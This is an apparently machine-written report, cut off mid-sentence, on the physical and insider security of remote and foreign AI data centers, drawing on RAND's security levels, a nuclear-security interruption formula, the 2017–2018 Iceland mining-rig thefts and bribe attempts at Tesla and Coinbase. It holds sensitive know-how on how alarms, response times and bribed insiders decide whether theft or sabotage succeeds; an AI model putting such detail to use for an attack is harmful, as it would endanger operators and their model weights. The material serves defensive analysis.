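# Physical and insider security of AI data centers in remote places and foreign countries

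## What an AI campus holds and who protects it

An AI campus is a site of one or more large data centers, with its power supply, where a company trains or runs frontier AI models (the most capable ones of their day). Most existing data centers are in or near cities. Many new ones are going up in rural counties, and some AI companies are building in foreign countries, largely because they can find enough land and electricity there. The nearest police to a rural site may be a sheriff's office with a few deputies on shift, and a foreign government may control both the police and the courts at a site abroad. The question is whether these locations make it more likely that someone steals the models, wrecks the site, or gets someone who works there to help an attacker.

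No one has publicly documented a theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from a remote campus. Most of the evidence must therefore come from other data centers, electrical substations, nuclear sites and an embassy, which partly resemble such a campus, some more closely than others.

### What is on the site and who works there

Accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, fill the racks of the main halls. Fast cables connect them to one another, and fiber-optic lines connect the site to the outside world. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so a campus also needs a large cooling plant. Power arrives at high voltage through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and batteries and generators supply power when the grid fails. The chips cannot run for long without power or cooling, so an attacker can stop them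 without getting near them.

The average data center covered 224 acres in 2024 and the biggest campuses about 1,000, according to Darbro's essay on rural projects for the University of Chicago's Sustainability Dialogue. Some newer plans are far larger. Officials in Stokes County, North Carolina, rezoned about 1,845 acres for one project, and the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, approved another of 40,000 acres, or more than 62 square miles. If that site were square, a fence around it would be over 31 miles long.

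An AI campus differs from other expensive industrial plant because it holds model weights, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, put the weights of a frontier model at terabytes of data. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The report estimated that running a copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would still need chips and the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together), but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

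Other secrets are mostly kept elsewhere. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from the same organization, points out that research know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can reveal it in a short conversation. Weights are easier to gather in one place and guard. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on AI security, said in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, but she expected companies to scale back this practice. If they do, protecting a model will depend more on the security of the campus.

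Construction brings hundreds of temporary workers. After they leave, according to Darbro, the full-time jobs are for facilities managers, security staff and technicians, and the companies that supplied the chillers, generators and servers send their own people to service them. Most of the researchers work elsewhere. Thiergart thought it would be "extremely hard" to get frontier engineers to move to the desert. So the people with physical access to the machines and the people who develop the models are largely different groups, and the developer may know many of the first group only through a contractor's paperwork. Anyone in either group can become an insider, someone who misuses authorized access, willingly or under pressure.

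### Copying, sabotage, and insiders as a route to either

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for a long time that it has lost control of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that the thief could then remove the model's safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer.

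Sabotage doesn't require taking anything off the site. It can be as crude as damaging a transformer, and an attacker can do it from outside the fence, as the 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf showed. Thiergart also worries about hidden tampering with training data, or with the model itself, that merely makes the model perform worse and wastes the owner's resources. She expects the temptation to grow as AI systems take over more of AI research, because a rival who loses even weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. This is a forecast about a race between states, and she admits that no one knows how long the delay would have to be.

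Insiders can misuse their access to do either of these things. RAND lists bribes, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the methods open to an attacker, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A technician with a badge can walk through doors that an outsider would have to defeat. But many insider cases have nothing to do with a campus. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design, a case in which the location of Google's data centers made no difference.

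A measure against one harm can be useless against another. Limits on outgoing network traffic protect model weights but not an electrical transformer, which needs physical protection such as a wall around the substation. The building rules in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore depend on whether the operator fears only theft or sabotage as well.

### The public record on stolen weights

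As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND cited two leaks, one of a Meta language model in 2023 and one of a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, but was sure of only one irreversible leak of a model then at the frontier. Meta was already giving its model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online, so nobody had to break in to get it.

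A later case comes closer to theft. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the US start-up Fireworks AI noticed on October 6, 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The company began telling customers the next day, and at first saw no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. On October 24 the intruders got into its development machines through a breach at a cloud supplier. On November 10 the company disclosed that the intruders had accessed some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. This falls short of stealing a working frontier model. The intruders apparently wanted to make money by reselling access to AI models, and they worked entirely over the network.

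So short a list could mean that there have been very few thefts or that capable thieves go unnoticed. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Theft is also harder to notice when the thief copies a file and leaves the original in place. The record does suggest that the known intruders so far found it easier to break in over the network than to enter the site physically.

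### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND listed 38 methods of attack on model weights in nine categories. Only one category is unauthorized physical access, which ranges from planted devices to an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by people, time and money, and for each class described a Security Level, SL1 to SL5, that should be able to stop it. The table gives the attacker for each level, in the wording that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, and the main measures for the building and its staff. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

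| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it asks of the site and its staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards; entry for authorized people only; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices; an insider threat program |
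| SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | More guards; a log of all access; no personal devices near the weights; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone; routine inspection of devices; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

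SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to account for a bribed technician. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were well below. RAND had judged a year earlier that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

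RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less on the higher levels. Opinions there ranged from the view that SL3 measures would hold off anybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder the top class of attacker. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

The scale also measures only protection against theft, so a developer could protect its weights to a high standard and still depend on a substation behind a chain-link fence. Even for theft, RAND stresses that good defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for poor ones against another, so excellent software security does not protect against a bribed guard.

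### Where the new sites are going

In a Pew Research Center analysis, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) counted 3,068 operating data centers in the United States and 1,556 planned ones as of February 2026. Only 13% of the operating data centers are in rural areas, compared with 67% of the planned ones. That works out to about 400 rural data centers now and about 1,040 more planned. If developers built every planned data center, the rural number would more than triple, but about two-thirds of American data centers would still be urban.

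The South has 48% of the planned sites, and the South and Midwest together have three-quarters. Virginia has the most (287), followed by Texas (170) and Georgia (141). *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, a trade press article from Data Center Frontier, says the shift happened because developers now choose sites mainly for available power, whereas they used to care more about latency, the time a signal takes to reach the user.

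These figures are a rough guide to AI campuses. Seets and Radde count a small server building and a 1,000-acre campus as one each, and they do not separate AI from other uses. Their "planned" category includes land that a developer has only set aside. The rural share among the largest AI sites could well be higher than 67%, since those sites need the most land and power, but the data don't show whether it is. The data also cover only the United States.

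### Four kinds of local capacity

An operator can employ its own guards, but beyond the fence it depends on local capacity, meaning what the surrounding jurisdiction can supply. Local capacity comes in four kinds, and a place can be strong in one and weak in another.

Police matter most during a break-in, and their usefulness then depends on how many officers are on duty, how far away they are and whether they could stop the intruders. Emergency services matter after a fire, an explosion or an injury, whoever caused it. A fire crew that has never trained for a hall full of batteries may have to stand back and wait. Regulators can set minimum security standards for substations and data centers before anything happens, and can send inspectors to check whether owners meet them.

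Counterintelligence agencies, which look for foreign spies, and courts matter most against insider threats. Police patrols won't stop a foreign agent who cultivates a technician over several months of dinners. Someone has to notice the agent, and a court has to be willing to convict the technician. Companies cannot easily detect such agents themselves because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

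Remoteness is a poor measure of how well a state can protect a campus. A rural American county may have only two deputies on the road at night, but it comes under the same federal courts and FBI as Manhattan. A campus outside a foreign capital may have armed police five minutes away and a formidable counterintelligence service, but both answer to the host state. If that state wants the model weights, the same police and intelligence service could help it take them. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and that companies will find it "significantly harder" to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil.

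The Pew figures also need careful reading, because Seets and Radde use the Census Bureau's urban-rural classification, which describes settlement patterns and doesn't measure how long a deputy takes to arrive. A rural site on the edge of the northern Virginia cluster has little in common with one in a sparsely populated county in west Texas. Their most useful figure for judging local capacity may be that 39% of planned data centers are in counties that currently have none, so the local fire department and sheriff will start with no experience with them.

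### Guards, barriers and the clock

Nuclear security engineers have a standard way to work out whether guards would arrive in time. Sandia Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed it in the 1970s and called it EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives the derivation and programs for running it on a pocket calculator.

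The method compares two times. Delay time is how long barriers hold up an intruder after the first detection. Response time is how long after an alarm a force able to stop the intruder arrives. For a single point of detection, the chance of interrupting the intruder is

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × Φ((D − R) / √(σd² + σr²))

where D is the average delay, R the average response time, and σd and σr their standard deviations, which measure how much each varies from one occasion to the next. P(communication) is the chance that the alarm actually reaches the responders. The last term is the chance that they get there before the delay runs out. Bennett and Sasser treat the two times as independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), so the gap between them is also normal, with an average of D − R and a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. The function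 Φ converts the result into a probability: it is 0.5 when the two averages are equal, 0.84 when the delay is longer by one standard deviation of the gap, and 0.98 when it is longer by two.

At a hypothetical campus, barriers hold for 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and on-site guards take 5 minutes to arrive, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Sensors detect 90% of intruders, and 95% of alarms get through. The 5-minute gap divided by √(9 + 2.25), or 3.35, is 1.49, so the probability that guards who receive an alarm arrive in time is Φ(1.49), or 0.93. Multiplying by 0.9 and 0.95 gives a probability of about 0.80 that the intruder is detected, the alarm gets through and the guards arrive in time.

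Now replace the guards with deputies who need 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 9. The gap is minus 20 minutes, the divisor is 9.49, and Φ(−2.11) is less than 0.02. The chance of interruption drops to about 0.015, or one in 67. (The 1978 programs used a simpler curve in place of Φ and would have given 0.79 and 0.023.)

The standard deviations in the example are all 30% of the average. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) takes this rule of thumb for response times from tests at Sandia. If it holds for barriers too, only the ratio of delay to response matters. Barriers that hold twice as long as the responders take to arrive give 0.80, whether the times are 10 minutes and 5 or an hour and 30 minutes. A campus that relies on deputies 30 minutes away could therefore get back to 0.80 in principle, but it would need barriers that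 last an hour. Posting guards on the site will usually be easier. Distance from the police is therefore a poor guide to a campus's security unless one also knows who is on duty inside the fence.

Barriers that slow an intruder help only after the intruder has been detected. Bennett and Sasser work through an imaginary plant where the outermost sensor catches 30% of intruders and two sensors further in catch 97% each. With a response time of 4 minutes, the chance of interrupting the intruder is only 0.35, because the first of the better sensors goes off when the intruder has just 3.6 minutes of work left. Improving the outermost sensor from 30% to 80% raises the chance to 0.75. Cutting the response time to 2 minutes instead raises it to 0.91. Security in depth adds layers of control outside the protected room to make early detection more likely. A large rural plot gives the owner room to spot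 someone a long way from the building, provided that the owner monitors 31 miles of fence.

Barriers close to the target help for the same reason. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise about sabotage at an imaginary reactor, guards who arrive in 146 seconds have a 0.54 chance of interrupting the intruder, which rises to 0.88 if they arrive in 90 seconds. Adding two minutes of delay with barriers at the target raises the chance to 0.99, and adding a fence sensor after that doesn't visibly change it.

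### Why the way out matters for chips and not for data

Someone who steals an object has to get away with it, which gives guards more time to respond. In the same exercise, a thief needs about 11 minutes, including 140 seconds to leave the site, while a saboteur needs a little over 5. Part of the difference comes from a thicker wall on the thief's path. If thieves drive off with a truckload of chips, deputies who arrive after half an hour would be too late to stop the break-in but might still intercept the truck on the road. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chip theft as probably much easier to prevent than weight theft, and suggests that ordinary fences and cameras are likely to be enough if several countries can monitor them jointly.

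If a thief sends the weights out over a cable, police cannot intercept them on the road. Arresting the thief after the transfer finishes recovers the computer but not the copy that was sent. Police may recover a stolen drive before anybody reads it, but they could hardly prove that no one had made another copy. A late arrest for sabotage may deter the next attempt, but it cannot prevent the harm, which is complete when the intruder reaches the target.

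Defenders can also delay the theft of data, though. RAND's SL4 includes hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At 10 megabits a second, for example, a single terabyte would take more than nine days to leave, which is long enough for even a slow investigation to interrupt the theft. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

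The formula gives only the chance that responders arrive in time. Ozkutuk and Chirayath multiply this by the probability that the force then defeats the intruder, which depends on numbers, training and weapons. Two deputies may reach a campus promptly and still be no match for the attackers. A door that delays a burglar for ten minutes may delay a trained team for only one, so a figure for delay or response means little without a design basis threat, the official description of the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat.

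Help from an insider also lowers the chance of interrupting an attack. Ozkutuk and Chirayath simulated attacks on a hypothetical nuclear institute, with 100,000 runs for each combination of attacker and inside help. The average chance of interrupting an outsider who knew the layout and its weak points was 0.83. It fell to 0.81 when an insider disabled detection along the path, to 0.77 when the insider removed the delay, and to 0.73 when the insider did both.

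That decline is fairly gentle, but the simulation probably overstates how well a real campus is defended, because its attacker is still an outsider who must cross the site. A technician who copies or breaks something during a normal shift passes no barrier and may set off no alarm, in which case even nearby guards have nothing to respond to. The usual remedy is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with the protected asset or acting on it alone, so that a colleague takes the place of the sensor. It works as long as the colleague is paying attention and the two have not both been bribed.

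## Data center thefts in Iceland, 2017–2018

Between December 5, 2017 and January 16, 2018, thieves in Iceland broke into four data centers and tried twice to break into a fifth but failed. All five held computers for mining cryptocurrency, which run calculations around the clock to earn new coins. Forensic Focus' *Case Study*, which centers on Cellebrite's phone-analysis tools but has an Icelandic detective among its sources, lists cheap geothermal energy, cheap warehouse space and a cold climate as reasons miners came to Iceland. Some of the same reasons now draw AI companies to rural counties.

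*New documents shine a light on Iceland’s ‘Bit Bitcoin Heist’*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Modern Consensus, draws on the court papers to give the fullest account of the charges. Its writer admits that his Icelandic is poor, and some of his details conflict with other reports, so the article is more reliable for the order of events than for exact figures.

### Six attempts in six weeks

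On December 4 Sindri Þór Stefánsson, whom the press later called the ringleader, rented a white van in Akureyri, in northern Iceland. The van was returned three days later after covering about 1,300 km, and a camera had recorded it near the first site. The gang stole 100 machines there. According to the cryptocurrency site CoinGeek, the machines belonged to a firm called Algrim Consulting. Crowdfund Insider's *Six Alleged Bitcoin Mining Equipment Thieves Convicted in Iceland*, citing the Icelandic outlet DV, puts the theft between 10:20 p.m. and 9 a.m. the next morning. The gang then tried the Borealis Data Center at Ásbrú, where an alarm stopped them.

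On December 15 the thieves took 28 machines from a small site in Borgarnes, in western Iceland. Police believed they had climbed in through a window left open by a broken ventilation unit. The site's computer system logged the first machine going offline at 2:30 a.m. and the last five minutes later, but the police didn't hear about the theft until morning. According to Forensic Focus, the data center owners were reluctant to publicize the break-ins because they didn't want to upset their foreign investors, and the investigation began with the Borgarnes owner's report.

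According to Modern Consensus, police arrested an accomplice the next day and Stefánsson the day after that. Both men must have been free again soon, because they later admitted to taking part in a January theft. Late on Christmas Day, cameras at Ásbrú filmed two men trying to get in through a window covered only by a sheet of canvas. The alarm went off again and they got nothing. Phone records placed Stefánsson nearby.

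The January theft was the largest. Sometime between 3 and 5 a.m. on January 16, men dressed as security guards entered a data center of the IT company Advania on the Reykjanes peninsula, switched off the alarm with a working code and left with 225 machines worth over $1 million. They seemed to know where the cameras were. One of the security guards was on duty that night, and his phone records tied him to Stefánsson. He denied any part in it, but the court convicted him with the others. (Crowdfund Insider places this theft at Borealis, probably by mistake, since the court awarded compensation to Advania.)

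Most reports put the total haul at about 600 computers worth almost $2 million, as does the Associated Press story *Hundreds of computers stolen in the 'Big Bitcoin Heist'*, published in The National. DV gave counts for three of the thefts, which total only 353 computers. The other 250 or so may have come from the fourth break-in, about which very little is public, or the larger figure may include parts, since Forensic Focus mentions motherboards and power accessories among the stolen goods. DV's figures for the losses total $1.7 million, but only about half of that was the value of the stolen property, and the rest was damage that resulted from the thefts.

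### The arrests, the escape and the missing machines

Detectives used camera footage to identify the rental cars, and then the people who had rented them. They followed those people with trackers and wiretaps, and made several arrests within about a week. On January 31, police searched the house of Stefánsson's mother-in-law and found a pair of his jeans containing a hand-drawn plan of Advania's server room and the rental agreement for a car that matched the one at the Advania theft. Police arrested 11 people in all.

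On April 17, 2018, Stefánsson left Sogn, an open prison in southern Iceland, apparently through a window. The prison is 59 miles from the international airport, according to Gray (2018), *Suspected Mastermind Behind the 'Big Bitcoin Heist' Escapes Prison Through a Window*. He flew to Sweden the next morning on the same plane as Iceland's prime minister. The trade publication DCD reported that his ticket was in another name. The police said they hadn't known he was in an open prison, according to Iceland Monitor's *Escaped prisoner was on same flight as Iceland's PM* (2018). He argued that his custody order had already expired and he was free to go. Police in Amsterdam arrested him on April 22, and by June, Iceland Monitor reported, he was back in Iceland under a travel ban and wearing a tracking device.

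In January 2019 the Reykjanes District Court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, according to Iceland Monitor's *Four and a half year of prison for bitcoin heist suspect* (2019). One of the others got two and a half years and another got 20 months. According to DV, the remaining four got between six and 18 months, including 15 months for the guard. The court also ordered the seven to pay Advania 33 million krónur, or about $274,000.

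Nobody found the stolen machines. Soon after the thefts, the police monitored electricity use across the country, because hundreds of mining computers draw a lot of power, and asked electricians, internet providers and storage companies to report unusual requests. About 600 mining machines later turned up in China, but the Icelandic authorities could not identify them as the stolen ones.

### What let the thieves in

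Alarms seem to have made the clearest difference. At Ásbrú the thieves set off a working alarm twice and left with nothing both times. At Advania they could turn the alarm off, and they took more than at any other site with a known count. No account describes guards or police catching them at Ásbrú, so the sound was probably enough to make them leave. The interruption formula instead assumes an intruder who keeps working until a response force arrives, and a trained team that knew how long the police would take might well have done so.

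Inside help is well established for January, but there is no good evidence of it for December. A guard was convicted, and the sketch of the server room is consistent with inside help. But the alarm code had reportedly not changed since 2014, and the uniforms were of a type that the security company stopped using that year. Anyone who worked there in 2014 could in principle have supplied both. An old code is probably a more common problem than a corrupt guard, and here it would have given somebody else a way in even if the company had vetted the man on duty perfectly.

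It is fairly safe to infer that the sites had few staff. If the owners of the first site could only place the theft within a span of nearly 11 hours, probably nobody was awake in the building. At Borgarnes the computers recorded the theft to the minute, but nobody acted on the record until morning, so apparently nobody was monitoring them. The buildings were also cheap. DCD had visited a Borealis mining site and found the doors open and the building rather like a chicken farm.

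The evidence that isolation helped the thieves is weaker. Two of the four burglaries were on the Reykjanes peninsula, which has the country's main airport, and Borgarnes is a town. A witness noticed a large white van near the first data center, and another person reported seeing two people in dark clothes changing the number plates on a rental car. Remoteness may have helped simply because few people walk past a warehouse at 3 a.m., but the thieves were not working in uninhabited areas.

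No published account gives a police response time for any of the six attempts. The distance to the police may not have mattered, because there is no sign that an alarm reached them while the thieves were still inside in the thefts that succeeded. The operator of a remote AI campus would therefore do well to start with an alarm that an insider can't silence alone and a person who will act on it at night.

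### What the small country made easier

Iceland's small population and few main roads helped the police a great deal. On the night of the Borgarnes theft, a toll camera recorded Stefánsson, with a second vehicle six seconds behind him. The second driver kept his face out of the picture, but the camera caught a tattoo and a leather bracelet when he reached out to pay. The court used these to identify him. One call to a car rental office connected Stefánsson with the van.

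Yet identifying suspects did not stop the thefts. If the December arrest dates are right, police arrested the two main suspects two days after the Borgarnes theft, and the gang carried out its biggest burglary a month later. Iceland's small number of exits didn't help much either. The most wanted man in the country left through its main airport, and hundreds of computers disappeared from the island even though police were monitoring the power grid.

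Several suspects also refused to unlock their phones. The police had to send Stefánsson's to Cellebrite's laboratory in Munich, where the company recovered messages that led to another suspect, in Spain. Detective Inspector Eiríkur Guðni Ásgeirsson was not sure that there would have been convictions without these messages, though he said so in a case study about Cellebrite's products, which is a reason to discount his statement somewhat. Iceland secured the convictions and recovered its fugitive partly because police and companies in Germany, Spain and the Netherlands were within reach and willing to help.

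The toll cameras, wiretaps and court orders helped only because the Icelandic state wanted to catch the thieves, and a company with a campus abroad can't assume its host government will want to do the same.

### From mining machines to AI accelerators

Stealing the computers from an AI campus would be much harder. One person can unplug and carry a mining computer, which is how 28 of them could go offline in five minutes. A rack of current AI accelerators can weigh more than a ton and is connected to coolant pipes. It is also usually in use for paid work or a training run, so somebody is likely to notice within minutes if it goes offline. A campus that meets even RAND's SL2 also has guards.

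In the autumn of 2026, thieves in California stole six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million (Tom's Hardware, *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of accelerator. Each pallet was worth an average of $1.9 million, about as much as everything the gang took in Iceland. The thieves collected the shipment in a truck disguised as a food delivery vehicle, according to Lilly (2026), *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment*.

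Stolen AI accelerators are also harder to profit from than stolen mining machines. A mining machine earns money for whoever plugs it in, so the Icelandic thieves could profit without a buyer. An accelerator is worth little without a server, cooling and customers, and its serial number can identify it as stolen if the new owner asks the maker for support. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, similarly says that the equipment and copper wire police recovered at a truck stop near Chicago were valuable but probably hard to resell because they were so specialized. Resale can't be much of an obstacle for better-organized gangs, though. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves send hardware on to China, where a serial number on an American police list may not worry the buyer.

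All of these thefts happened on the road or in the freight system. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites experts who estimate that over $100 million worth of AI data center components has been stolen since June 2026 alone, while Tom's Hardware reports hundreds of millions. The thieves' methods include hacking accounts and faking GPS signals. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) cites a freight security consultant, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective, who says thieves deliberately collide with trucks traveling from Silicon Valley to Southern California.

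There appears to be no reliable public report from 2025 or 2026 of anyone stealing AI accelerators from an operating data center. The closest is *NVIDIA H100 GPU Thefts* (Moore, 2026). Its headline places the thefts inside AI data centers, but the story opens at a construction site outside Phoenix, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed it. The lack of reports is consistent with the idea that operating data centers are harder to rob than trucks. It is not strong evidence, because an AI company might keep a burglary quiet for the sake of its investors, as the Icelandic owners wanted to.

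Reported cargo thefts have so far clustered in California and around Chicago, where freight is concentrated, and nothing in the reports suggests that shipments to rural sites are at greater risk. Deliveries to a remote campus do travel farther, though, and a truck on an empty highway is far from help. The risk shrinks once the chips are installed, although replacements and upgrades still have to be shipped.

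Stealing accelerators is also a poor way to steal a model. Their working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a thief gets the hardware but no usable weights. Storage drives keep their contents, so the owner depends on encryption to protect them. The January break-in at Advania is more relevant to the security of model weights than the freight thefts, because outsiders had up to two hours in a server room with the alarm off and a guard on their side. They used the time to carry out boxes, but they could as easily have copied a drive or tampered with a machine.

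## Bribe offers to workers at Tesla in Nevada and at Coinbase's contractor in India

The Advania burglars had help from a guard, and court papers from Nevada describe in unusual detail how outsiders try to recruit such an insider. In August 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, offered a worker at Tesla's battery factory up to $1 million to install malware (malicious software) on the company's network. The factory is in thinly populated Storey County, so the case is a rough test of whether a remote location makes insiders easier to recruit.

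The fullest account of the Nevada bribe offer is an affidavit by Michael Hughes, an FBI agent, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020). Hughes does not name the worker or the company, but the Latin Times reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed that Tesla was the target.

### The offer and the arrest

The two men had met in 2016. On July 16, 2020, Kriuchkov messaged the worker that he was coming to the United States and would like to visit. He entered on a tourist visa, drove from San Francisco to Nevada on July 31 and took a hotel room in Sparks, next to Reno. For the first few days he behaved like a friend on vacation. He drove the worker and two companions to Lake Tahoe and paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling at his hotel, but he tried to stay out of a group photograph.

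On the evening of August 3, in a bar, he told the worker the real reason for his visit. He belonged to a group that paid employees to let malware into their companies' networks. While a noisy attack from outside distracted Tesla's security staff, the group would copy the company's data, then threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid a ransom. The worker would get $500,000.

The worker told Tesla's security office, and Tesla told the FBI. Hughes gives no date for this, but it took at most four days, because FBI agents were watching when the two men met again on August 7 in a rental car at a Reno gas station. The agents had the worker's consent to record the conversation.

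At that meeting the worker asked for $1 million, with $50,000 in advance. Kriuchkov expected to earn $500,000 himself and was willing to give up most of it. By August 18 the group had agreed to the $1 million and halved Kriuchkov's share. The group said it never paid anyone in advance, then agreed to send about $10,000, then postponed that payment because everyone was focused on another extortion that was about to pay out.

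After the FBI contacted Kriuchkov, he drove overnight to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020). He was arrested there on August 22, 19 days after the first offer. He pleaded guilty the following March. A judge then sentenced him to roughly the time he had already served, followed by deportation, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*. The Latin Times reports that he was sentenced to 10 months and had to pay about $14,825, the amount the investigation had cost the company.

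### What protected Tesla

According to Hughes, the worker cooperated out of patriotism toward the United States and a sense of obligation to the company, and he asked for neither money nor help with his immigration status. Fortune (2020) describes him as a Russian immigrant. The FBI found no criminal record, so an ordinary background check would correctly have found nothing against him. It also wouldn't have revealed that a man he had met four years earlier would offer him a large bribe.

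The worker's loyalty would have achieved much less without an agency able to act on it. Hughes handled counterintelligence cases in the FBI's Reno office. The FBI watched and recorded the meetings, translated the conversations from Russian, and checked border, phone and car rental records. A rural sheriff could hardly have done all this alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* credits three FBI field offices and the sheriff of Washoe County, which includes Reno, but doesn't mention Storey County's sheriff.

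Kriuchkov met the worker at his home, in restaurants and in parked cars, mostly around Reno. He had no need to go near the factory, so Storey County's deputies could do little, however many of them patrolled outside it.

The bribe attempt also moved much more slowly than a break-in, in which minutes matter. Kriuchkov's negotiations lasted more than two weeks, and his group said it would need another 10 to 12 days to prepare the malware after reaching a deal. That was enough time for an agent to drive in from anywhere in the state. Whether the worker reports the offer therefore probably matters much more than how close the site is to police.

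This case became public because the bribe failed, so it is a poor guide to how often bribes work. Kriuchkov claimed that the group had a helper inside each of several earlier target companies, and that the first of them still worked at his company three and a half years later. There is good reason to doubt him, because he was trying to reassure a nervous man. He also admitted that one project had collapsed because the insider failed. But if he was telling the truth about the other helpers, they would be missing from the court records.

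Kriuchkov's group would have had to reveal itself to collect a ransom. A state that had copied a model's weights would have every reason to keep quiet, so the developer would depend even more on the worker's report or on its own monitoring.

### Coinbase's overseas support staff

At Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, attackers did succeed in paying several contractors and employees in customer support jobs outside the United States to collect information, according to Arab News' *Coinbase warns of up to $400 million hit from cyberattack* (2025). On May 11, 2025, someone emailed the company claiming to have customer account information and internal documents, and demanded $20 million to keep them private. Coinbase refused and disclosed the breach four days later in a regulatory filing.

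SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) says the bribed agents worked for outside vendors and gave the attackers access to the support system. The attackers used information from it to deceive customers. According to Weiss and Roberts (2025), the breach affected fewer than 1% of the customers who traded in a typical month, or tens of thousands of people.

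Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025) reports that the stolen data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and parts of bank account numbers, but no passwords or private keys (the secret codes that control a customer's coins). Coinbase initially estimated that it would spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and on reimbursing customers, which is 9 to 20 times the ransom demand and thousands of dollars for each affected customer.

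Coinbase fired the people involved and referred them to law enforcement, according to Fox Business' *Coinbase estimates cyberattack could cost crypto exchange up to $400M*. In December, seven months after the disclosure, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced the arrest in India of a former customer service agent (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). The arrest is a sign that a foreign state will sometimes act against people who betray an American company.

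The Coinbase case most resembles an AI campus in how the workers were employed. Many technicians at a campus will also work for a vendor, far from headquarters, and may have little attachment to the company whose secrets they handle. But they can be given less access than support agents, who have to see customers' records, because replacing a failed part doesn't require reading the model's weights. If the operator keeps the weights encrypted whenever they leave the chips, a bribed technician may have nothing useful to copy, though he could still damage equipment.

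The campus is worse off than Coinbase in another respect, because a model's weights are a single set of files and one insider who can copy them may be enough to steal the whole model. Coinbase's attackers paid several people and still got records for less than 1% of customers.

### How far a bribe goes against a wage

A Tesla worker earning a hypothetical $50,000 a year would need 10 years to earn the $500,000 that Kriuchkov first offered and 20 years to earn the $1 million he offered later. But the $1 million was only a quarter of the $4 million that the group hoped to get from Tesla. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and a thief who valued a model at that amount could offer the same share, $19.5 million.

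Wages still affect the smallest bribe that would work. Suppose that one technician earns $80,000 a year and another, in a poorer country, earns $8,000. A $1 million bribe is worth 12.5 years' pay to the first and 125 years' pay to the second. If each would want five years' pay, the attacker would have to offer $400,000 to the first technician and $40,000 to the second.

The risk of getting caught belongs in the calculation too. Suppose a technician cares only about money, loses the bribe if caught, and also suffers a loss L from prison, unemployment and ruined prospects. With a probability p of getting caught, taking a bribe B pays on average if

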